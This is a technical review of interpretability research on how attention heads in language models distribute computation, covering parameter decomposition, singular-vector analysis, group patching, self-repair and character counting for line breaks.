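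Scaling up the output of one head from either group was enough to change the answer, and scaling up several together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" took more steering than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that a single mismatch is enough to reject it. That would be a distributed computation, but proving it would require removing the heads, alone and in groups, without scaling up their outputs.

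#### Many pairs, many heads

Attention scores rarely depend on one pair of features. Given *"I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary"*, Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms are weak, so these two matches need at least two dimensions of the QK circuit. This fits the poor results He and colleagues had with narrow QK circuits and Jermyn and colleagues had with single pairs of directions.

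In a shorter version of the prompt with "Aunt Sally", the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and the model began to predict generic aunt names. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of all the others fixed, which suggests self-repair. The number of heads they had to change is therefore an unreliable measure of how many are normally involved.

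### Explaining the competition between tokens

QK attribution decomposes an attention score, but after the softmax, the attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to one token because its score is high or because the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative influences.

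*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct search for some of these influences. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 small and used the same expansion into pairs to turn the output features into rules. A skip-gram rule, such as "If … then", works like a skip-trigram but activates a feature instead of predicting a token. An absence rule applies when another token draws attention away and prevents the activation.

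One feature, for example, fires near the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" is also in the sequence, it attracts the attention and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably describe this as a feature for web addresses and miss the exception. Such absence rules affected more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. When the researchers inserted one to four copies of a distracting token into other texts, the feature's activation fell further with each copy.

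Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. Each SAE covers only one head, so it can't find features that several heads produce together. Friedman and colleagues leave finding those features to future work.

Several studies from 2026 look for the relevant pairs more directly in the QK weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the score that a head would give every pair of SAE features, without needing a text in which both occur. This covers more pairs but still depends on how the SAE divides activations into features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) instead takes its directions from the head's own weight matrix, which it splits into independent parts. During training, a few of these parts came to account for much of the attention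 in Pythia heads that take part in the Mary-and-John task.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a learned dictionary. The method divides the space that queries and keys share into low-dimensional parts, where a matching query and key give a high score. In large language models, Lee and colleagues found such parts for semantic categories and for binding, which tracks which items in a text belong together. Because each part can have several dimensions, the method can treat "same category" as one operation, where an SAE might list a separate pair of features for every category.

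## Splitting the attention weights into parts that cross heads

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and Lorsa are separate networks that learn their units from a model's activations, which are the results of its computations. They can learn to reproduce those results differently from how the model computes them, so their units may not match anything in the model. Decomposing the weights reduces this risk because the parts are pieces of the model itself. Apollo Research (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that each hold one mechanism and can span several heads, neurons or layers. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue could be spread across neurons in several layers.

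*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how a replacement for part of a model can go wrong. Researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators trained transcoders to replace all four feed-forward layers of a small language model while preserving its final output. Some transcoders trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. When the researchers tested each group on the other kind of activations, the damage to the model's predictions grew 3- to 20-fold. The transcoders trained with errors had apparently learned to compensate for them as well as to imitate the layers. Parts made from the model's own weights did about equally well on both kinds of activations, although the best transcoders still beat them on the kind they had trained on.

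### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

The Goodfire team's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent has one reading direction $u_c$ and one writing direction $o_c$:

$$xW = \sum_c (x\cdot u_c)\,o_c + x\Delta$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the input with $u_c$ and adds that multiple of $o_c$ to the output. The subcomponents and a remainder $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original weights, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so their directions need not be perpendicular.

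A matrix like this can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which each input needs few subcomponents. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means removing it should not change the output. Training penalizes high importances and adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are important very often, which favors splitting those that serve two unrelated purposes.

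*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which used an earlier version of the method, explains why the second network must take context into account. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a network that received only the word's own vector would rate both occurrences of "bank" equally, even though the second probably matters more at "manager".

The next step tests the importances by ablation. The researchers multiply each subcomponent by

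$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,\rho_c, \qquad 0 \le \rho_c \le 1$$

and train the decomposition so that the altered model still makes the original predictions. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays. One with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, depending on $\rho_c$. Training uses random values of $\rho_c$ and also values from an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the combination that damages the predictions most.

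Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together could rate both as unimportant. The adversary can remove only the second, which raises the score by 5 and exposes the mistake. The adversary also rules out memorization, in which each text gets its own subcomponent that reproduces the model's output when all the others are absent. The output would stop matching the model's as soon as the adversary restored some of the others.

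An unrestricted adversary would be too strict because it could add up many tiny, harmless contributions from pieces not used for a given text, so the researchers make the adversary reuse its choices across many texts.

The model studied has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings. Each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The three attention case studies come from layer 1, the second layer, which has 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use.

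### The QK circuit as pairs of subcomponents

A layer's query matrix contains the query matrices of all its heads side by side. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction $u_c$ for the whole layer, but a separate slice $q_c^h$ of its writing direction for each head. Key subcomponents likewise have a reading direction $w_{c'}$ and slices $k_{c'}^h$. Apart from the remainders, multiplying the two matrices gives

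$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} u_c\left(q_c^h \cdot k_{c'}^h\right) w_{c'}^\top$$

Each pair contributes to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ by the amount

$$\frac{(x_i\cdot u_c)\left(q_c^h\cdot k_{c'}^h\right)(x_j\cdot w_{c'})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Only the middle factor depends on the head, so the same pair can act in several heads with different strengths. Layer 1 has 15 × 48 = 720 possible pairs.

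This model represents position by rotating queries and keys, so the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose the query token's reading is 4, the key token's reading is 2, and one head's middle factor, after the division, is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and −0.1 at a distance of 20. The pair then adds 4 to the score of the previous token and subtracts 0.8 from the score of a token 20 places back. If another head's factor is 0.25 at a distance of 1, the pair adds 2 to the previous token's score in that head.

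No query or key subcomponent had all its weight in a single head. This is only weak evidence of distributed computation, because a subcomponent can have some weight in a head without noticeably affecting where that head attends. The case studies provide better evidence.

### One pair behind recent-token attention

Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher looking for a previous-token head would choose it. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token. The Goodfire team began with the largest query subcomponent, number 316, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, which are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have the most weight in head 1 but also substantial weight in other heads.

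The team then calculated how strongly the pair interacts at each distance. In several heads the interaction was strongest for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Because both subcomponents are active almost everywhere, the pair acts much like a fixed preference for recent tokens, regardless of the words.

Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens, including in heads where it had been moderate.

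This is strong evidence that one piece of the query weights directs attention in several heads. It is weaker evidence that the heads work together, because the experiment measured attention patterns and removed the piece from all heads at once. To test whether the heads work together, researchers could remove the piece's slices one head at a time, then in groups, and measure how the model's predictions change.

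The heads could be copying the same information from the previous token or different information. To find out, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for ones with nothing in common. Two random heads of this size would score about

$$\frac{128}{768+128+1} \approx 0.14$$

The actual comparison gave more weight to directions along which activations vary more, and its baseline was random matrices weighted the same way. Compared with random subspaces, the heads' reading subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly less, and their writing subspaces about as much or slightly more. The heads therefore seem to read largely distinct information, although the differences from chance were small and the complete OV circuits of heads 1 and 2 were more alike than expected by chance.

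One possible reason is that a head's rank limits it to copying at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a layer must use several heads to copy more of the previous token's content.

### Syntax boundaries, "there is" and "it is"

Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, as well as some common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs subcomponent 119 on 16% of tokens. This pair tends to be strongest at longer distances, and its effect differs by head:

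| Head | Main effect of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | attention to boundaries a few tokens back |
| 1 | more attention from a boundary token to itself |
| 2 | weak attention to very recent boundaries |
| 3 | less clear, usually nearby boundaries of certain kinds |
| 4 | attention to boundaries many tokens back |

The apparent previous-token head thus takes part in a second computation, and the layer can attend to boundaries at several distances at once. The researchers suggest this helps the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation. The evidence is less direct than in the recent-token case because it comes from breaking down attention scores rather than from ablating subcomponent 119.

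The last case depends more on particular words. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she was", for example, it is active but mostly unimportant. The subcomponent can affect attention only when a matching key is present. Its two main matches are key subcomponents 218, which responds to "it", and 485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both query-key pairs act mainly in head 3 and less in head 5.

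The effect depends on two words together, so it is a simple, grammatical form of integration. It is also crude, because the pair for "it" responds both to "It is mine", where "it" refers to a thing, and to "It is raining", where "it" refers to nothing. The pair can also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers could not tell whether a better detector would need a later layer or a larger model.

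### Moving the meaning of "princess"

A fourth example from the same model is more closely related to meaning. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers traced this prediction backward and found that attention in the last layer moves information about being female from "princess" to "lost". The query and key subcomponents are active on almost every token, so the model is using its general previous-token attention. The value and output subcomponents carry the gender information, and removing the output subcomponent changed the top prediction to "his". An attention map would show only that "lost" attends to the word before it.

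The gender information comes from the first feed-forward layer, so late attention here only moves abstract content that an early layer has already produced.

The example also shows how a small circuit can seem more complete than it is. With only six subcomponents active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the full model. When the adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to keep, that probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443 under a similar attack. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but many others influence it, including some that would favour different words.

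### Distribution without superposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses "superposition" only for layers with more computations than heads. The case studies don't show superposition in this sense, since they identify only three computations in a layer of six heads.

The 720 pairs do not prove superposition either, because many hardly interact and a pair may be only part of a computation. A computation that needs several dimensions must appear as several rank-one pieces. The pairs for "it" and "there" also overlap enough that they might be parts of one detector. Proving superposition would require a defensible way to group pairs into computations and evidence that the groups outnumber the heads.

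The number of subcomponents is less arbitrary than the size of a transcoder's dictionary. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, the method consistently used 6,500 to 7,000, counted slightly differently from the earlier figure of 10,000. But runs with different random starting points did not find the same subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

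Like an SAE's sparsity penalty, the training objective favours subcomponents that cross heads. If two heads use the same reading direction to attend to the previous token, a single subcomponent with a slice in each head incurs about half the penalty of two separate subcomponents. The method should therefore merge the two, even if the heads work independently. A subcomponent that affects several heads is good evidence that those heads use the same reading direction, but not that they work together.

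The importances are also only approximately right. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With only the subcomponents rated above zero, the loss is 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary can still find damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents if it searches longer. After 20 search steps, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. The researchers do not expect complete robustness, but they have no clear standard for how much is enough.

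Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the method can be applied to any neural network architecture, though Goodfire expects scaling up to require further changes. A reader of the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the method favours pieces that matter on few tokens, while the most important circuits may be active on many. The method can find pieces that are active almost constantly, such as subcomponents 316 and 329. However, these two implement a simple positional preference, and the other attention examples mostly concern punctuation and grammar. It is unclear whether the method would find similarly clear pieces for complex meanings in a large model.

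### Splitting one head by its singular vectors

A less expensive approach keeps the head as the unit and splits its QK circuit by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_n \sigma_n\, a_n b_n^\top$$

Each part compares one direction in the query token, $a_n$, with one direction in the key token, $b_n$, and the singular value $\sigma_n$ sets the part's strength. The query directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions. The calculation requires no training.

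Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Each head has 64 parts, whose contributions add up to its attention score. To find which parts matter for a given pair of tokens, they discard the largest set whose contributions sum to zero or less. If two parts contribute 9 and 6 and the other 62 cancel out, the method keeps only those two. Heads that put most of their attention on one token usually needed 20 or fewer parts, and often just two or three. A previous-token head relied mainly on one part, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, presumably because it has to compare most aspects of a word.

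This sparse attention decomposition makes it easier to trace communication between heads. Many earlier heads seemed to influence a head that moves names when Franco and Crovella compared whole vectors, but a head that earlier work had identified as important stood out when they looked only along the few relevant directions. Removing an earlier head's contribution along these directions typically changed the vector's length by less than 1%, but it made the model worse at the task for almost all the connections they tested. Strengthening the contribution generally improved performance. The method can therefore reveal computation distributed across layers, even though it splits each head separately.

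*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examines when the directions correspond to features. In a toy model, a head had to attend when one feature occurred in the query token and another in the key token. After training, its QK circuit had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors matched the two features. For this single-pair case, the study proves that

$$a_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1, \qquad b_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$$

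Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the two features, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how all features on the query and key sides are spread over the available directions. If the spread is even, these matrices only rescale the features, so the singular vectors align with them exactly. An uneven spread tilts the singular vectors away from the features, but their average cosine similarity with the features was still above 0.75 when the unevenness was close to the highest level measured in GPT-2.

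Alignment with several features also requires those features to be nearly perpendicular, because the singular vectors are perpendicular. In the toy model, the features and attention weights were trained together, and the features moved apart until all 20 relevant pairs aligned. Each pair's different target strength also helped, because when two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the shared plane gives an equally valid decomposition, so the vectors need not match individual features.

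The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true features in advance. In the Mary-and-John heads of Pythia-160M, one to four parts typically accounted for the extra attention to a token. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this sparsity. The largest contributions often came from parts with small singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result. These results show that the singular vectors are well suited to the attention computation, but not that each one has a single meaning.

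The main weakness of this method for studying distribution within a layer is that it decomposes each head separately. A query direction that serves five heads, as subcomponent 316 may, can appear in five separate lists, which a researcher must then match. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* mentions evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads, but leaves open whether the heads use them in a coordinated way. Splitting the QK circuit also doesn't show what the heads copy. Two heads with the same singular vectors could copy the same information or, like the heads that attend to recent tokens, mostly different information.

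## Removing and swapping heads: causal tests

Attention patterns and decompositions suggest what a head might contribute to a model's answer. Researchers measure that contribution by changing the head's output while the model runs. Most of these experiments change one head at a time, which can give badly misleading results when heads work in groups.

### Replacing one head's output

A patching experiment needs two prompts that resemble each other but have different answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, paired "The number of a's in apple is" with "The number of a's in ada is". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, and patch one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one. Their measure, $\Delta$, is the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two likeliest wrong answers.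 The share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and −0.85 after the patch, patching the head has restored 0.15 of the 3-point difference, or 5%.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, replaces a head's weighted sum of values just before the output matrix, at one chosen token, then runs the rest of the model with that change. Patching at this point affects only one head, whereas changing keys or values in a model with grouped-query attention would affect several heads that share them.

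Wessel's experiments also have good controls. The prompts contain three-word patterns in which the last word repeats either the first word (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Wessel copies head outputs from a "donor" prompt with ten examples into a prompt with only one. One control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Another uses a donor that follows the same rule but has no words in common with the original prompt, so any remaining improvement must come from the rule.

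In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the heads that seem to encode the rule raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, whether or not the donor shared the prompt's words. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 17% to 71% when the donor shared the prompt's words and to 54% when it did not. The Gemma heads therefore seem to carry information about particular words as well as the rule.

### When single-head effects don't add up

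Suppose the right answer has a score of 1 when all the relevant heads work and 0 when none do. The table compares three arrangements. The "removed" columns show how far the score falls from 1, and the "restored" columns show how far it rises from 0.

| Arrangement | One head removed | Sum of single removals | All removed | One head restored | Sum of single restorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
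| Ten heads add 0.1 each | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two heads, either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two heads, both are necessary | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effects of individual heads sum to the effect of the group only when the heads are additive. In the other two arrangements, the individual effects sum to either zero or twice the group's effect, depending on whether the researcher removes or restores heads.

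For two heads, the interaction can be written as

$$I = v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\text{none})$$

where $v$ is the score with only the listed heads working. It is 0 for two of the additive heads, −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the pair in which both are necessary. Measuring it for every pair quickly becomes expensive. A model with 1,152 heads has 662,976 pairs and about 17 trillion sets of five, so researchers need some way to choose which groups to test.

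The choice of measure can also affect whether parts of a model appear to work separately or only together. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For 12 the total is +0.5, which means yes. Removing either part lowers the total to −0.5, which means no. Each part adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other is present, but anyone who recorded only the yes-or-no answer would conclude that they matter only together.

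### Adding up evidence for a fact

Chughtai and colleagues argue that language models recall facts in this additive way. They studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and measured how much each head's output directly raised the scores of possible answers. They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

Subject heads draw mainly on "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads draw mainly on "country" and promote many countries, regardless of the subject. To count as either type, a head had to get at least ten times as much of its effect from one source as from the other. Mixed heads draw on both. The feed-forward layers, like the relation heads, promote many answers of the right type.

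Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of both Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of both Italy and Spain. If these are the only three candidates, the subject heads alone give Italy a probability of 47%, tied with Rome. Together, the two groups give Italy a score of 4 and a probability of 79%.

Subject heads can also promote the wrong kind of answer. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". This is good evidence that the head isn't selecting the requested fact, and that other components have to outweigh it.

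Most of the evidence comes from breaking down scores rather than removing groups of heads, and the researchers wrote their small set of facts by hand. The 2025 experiment that reversed eight country heads in Mistral-7B is also evidence that some heads promote a whole category, but it did not test whether the contributions of such heads add to those of separate subject heads.

This computation is distributed in a fairly simple sense. Each group of heads does something that can be understood on its own, and the model adds their contributions together. This sum also combines the meaning of "Colosseum" with that of "country of", but a sum of separate contributions could not handle cases like "not good" and "not bad".

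### Five heads that carry a rhyme

A more recent experiment found a group of heads that had no visible effect individually. To find where models hold information about a rhyme before they begin the second line of a couplet, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave them the first line. After a line ending in "fright", for example, the second line might end in "night".

In Gemma-3-27B, researchers replaced the residual stream at the line break with one from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound. At the layer where this worked best, the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word in 63% of samples. They also replaced the output of individual heads at the line break, one at a time, in layers 27 to 45. None of these replacements had a measurable effect.

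They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line, and replaced the top heads together. Replacing one, two or three heads almost never changed the rhyme, but replacing five changed it in 46% of samples, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. Replacing more heads, up to ten, did not increase the effect.

A stricter test isolated what the heads get from the rhyme word. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the vector at that word replaced, saved the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the full effect. Adding more heads made the patch less effective, with 32% at fifteen heads. Patching control sets of heads had no effect at any size, and neither did patching the feed-forward layers.

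This is strong evidence that the five heads together carry the rhyme, but it doesn't show what each head contributes. Redundant heads could produce the same result, because when a patch changes one head, the other four still supply the original rhyme. Additive heads could too, because a line either rhymes with the new word or doesn't, and small changes in the scores may not change which word the model picks. To tell these apart, researchers could patch one head while removing the other four, and record the scores of the rhyming words instead of the finished line.

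The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. The behaviour also seems uncommon. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing those activations in every layer changed the rhyme in only 1% to 2% of samples, and both models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

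### Testing groups of increasing size

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. Each image had four panels containing a shape with a letter inside. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

The researchers designed pairs of images and questions so that different kinds of copied information would produce different letters. If a patch copied the other run's answer, the model would give the letter from the other image. If it copied only the location of the right panel, the model would give whatever letter its own image had there.

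They patched each of the 1,152 heads individually on 200 pairs and ranked the heads by effect. On 100 new pairs, they patched the top-ranked heads together in groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and chose the smallest group that succeeded at least 80% of the time. They then tested that group on 500 more pairs, so the final figures do not come from the data used to choose the heads.

Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 match the requested shape to its panel. Replacing their outputs with those from another run made the model use that run's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for sixteen random heads from the same layers. Another group of sixteen carries the location to the token where the answer begins. A third group, of 32 heads, uses the location to retrieve the letter, and replacing its queries redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases.

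The third group also shows redundancy. When the researchers blocked its attention to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the answer had also picked up the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. Blocking only the 32 heads would have made them seem unimportant.

Choosing heads by their causal effect worked better than choosing them by attention. The 32 heads selected by patching redirected the answer more often than the 100 heads that an earlier study had selected by attention, which did so in 64.2% of cases. Ma and Rui's five heads may therefore not be the best set. But ranking heads by their individual effects would not have worked for the rhyme, where every head scored near zero. It may also have failed in part of Gandikota and colleagues' study, which found no small set of heads that determined which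 panel came next when several panels contained the requested shape.

Wessel's experiments show how the same two groups of heads, one that encodes the rule and one that retrieves the word, can appear to interact differently. The prompt in these tests had no examples, so the rule had to come from the donor. The last two columns give gains in percentage points, calculated from Wessel's accuracy figures.

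| Model and rule | No patch | Rule heads | Retrieval heads | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA | 1.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABA | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.5% | 44.0% | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABB | 2.5% | 51.5% | 60.0% | 85.0% | 106.5 | 82.5 |

In Qwen3-4B, the groups seem to depend on each other on ABA but to overlap on ABB. Both patterns could result from measuring accuracy, even if the groups' contributions to the scores were additive. On ABA, one group alone may seldom raise the right word's score above those of its competitors. On ABB, either group often does so alone, which limits how much the other can add because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

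### Weak effects in letter counting

Datta and colleagues' letter-counting experiments gave much less definite results. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words containing a given letter one, two or three times. Probes read the count at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, but the accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

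Patching single heads restored less than 5% of the clean behaviour, and the effects were scattered over many layers. The study also mentions heads that restored at least 30%, but it does not reconcile the two figures, and it found no interpretable attention pattern in those heads. One head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, so inserting its output from the clean prompt made the right answer less likely.

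The researchers conclude that information about letters is fragmented across heads. This is possible, but they patched heads only one at a time, and the rhyme experiment also showed no apparent effect at that stage. The models also count so badly that they may have no working mechanism to find. Patching the top heads in groups of increasing size, on a task the model can do, would better test whether the information is distributed.

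### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for a missing one, in the Mary-and-John task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual-recall prompts.

One study compared how much each layer's output directly adds to the top answer's score with how far the score falls when that output is replaced. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers may also depend on the original output. In most layers it was smaller. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have taught it to compensate for missing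 parts.

Those experiments replaced whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency when they replaced single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is the correct token's score and DE is the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

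Some self-repair happens without a backup head. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the final scores, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token's score is 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head causes the rescaling to enlarge the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the new score is 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons in the feed-forward layers that partly cancel what earlier heads write, since they cancel less when a head writes less.

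Self-repair is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than the term suggests. A head can be the only one performing its function and still seem unimportant when removed, because later components compensate. Researchers can check for this by recording which later components change their output after the removal, or by holding those outputs fixed.

Kamath and colleagues froze the other heads' attention patterns in their experiment on aunts' names, which more than halved the number of heads they had to steer. They suspect that later heads begin attending to the name when earlier ones stop, but have not examined this in detail. Freezing the patterns blocks only that kind of compensation. The frozen heads can still copy different information, and the feed-forward layers and the rescaling can still respond.

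### Counting characters to break a line

The most detailed account of cooperating heads is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In the main example, the line has 42 characters so far and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break.

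#### Sharing the count

The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in the residual stream. The researchers averaged the stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages. A straight line would have to crowd neighbouring counts together or use very long vectors for high counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

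The curve is the sum of the first-layer heads' outputs. Each head writes along nearly a single direction, so none can produce the curve alone. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and each head switches at a different point.

One head switches after about four tokens and attends to at most the previous eight. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the line break, it promotes counts near 4 × 4 = 16. Once the line break is out of range, at least 12 tokens back, it promotes counts near 12 × 4 = 48. It also adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Alone, it only roughly indicates whether the line has just begun or is well under way, but heads with other switching points fill in the range.

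Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%. The second layer's heads refine the first layer's estimate, so the computation is spread across heads and layers. At least one head that helps measure line width also has unrelated functions in ordinary text.

#### Estimating the space left

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line breaks, and a group of boundary heads compares that width with the current count. The model represents count and width as two curves, and a boundary head's QK circuit rotates them relative to each other so that each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

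One boundary head can't determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar with 5 left and with 17. Suppose it writes 0.6 in both cases, and a second head with a different offset writes 0.1 with 5 left and 0.8 with 17 left. The pair of values then distinguishes the two cases. Haiku has sets of about three such heads in several layers. In the set that the researchers examined most closely, one head's output changes most with 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters left, another's with 10 to 20, and the third's with 5 to 15. Each head's output moves along nearly a straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which every distance has a different position.

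Later layers represent the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at identifying line breaks, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

#### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the character count from one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. As a control, they used random sets of dimensions of the same size.

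They also changed the count directly. At the end of the "aluminum" line, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing only the six relevant dimensions in three neighbouring layers, with a matching change at the previous token, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The same two kinds of experiment also worked on the two dimensions that represent the number of characters remaining.

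A third test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. Insertions that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break also tended to lower the probability of a new one more.

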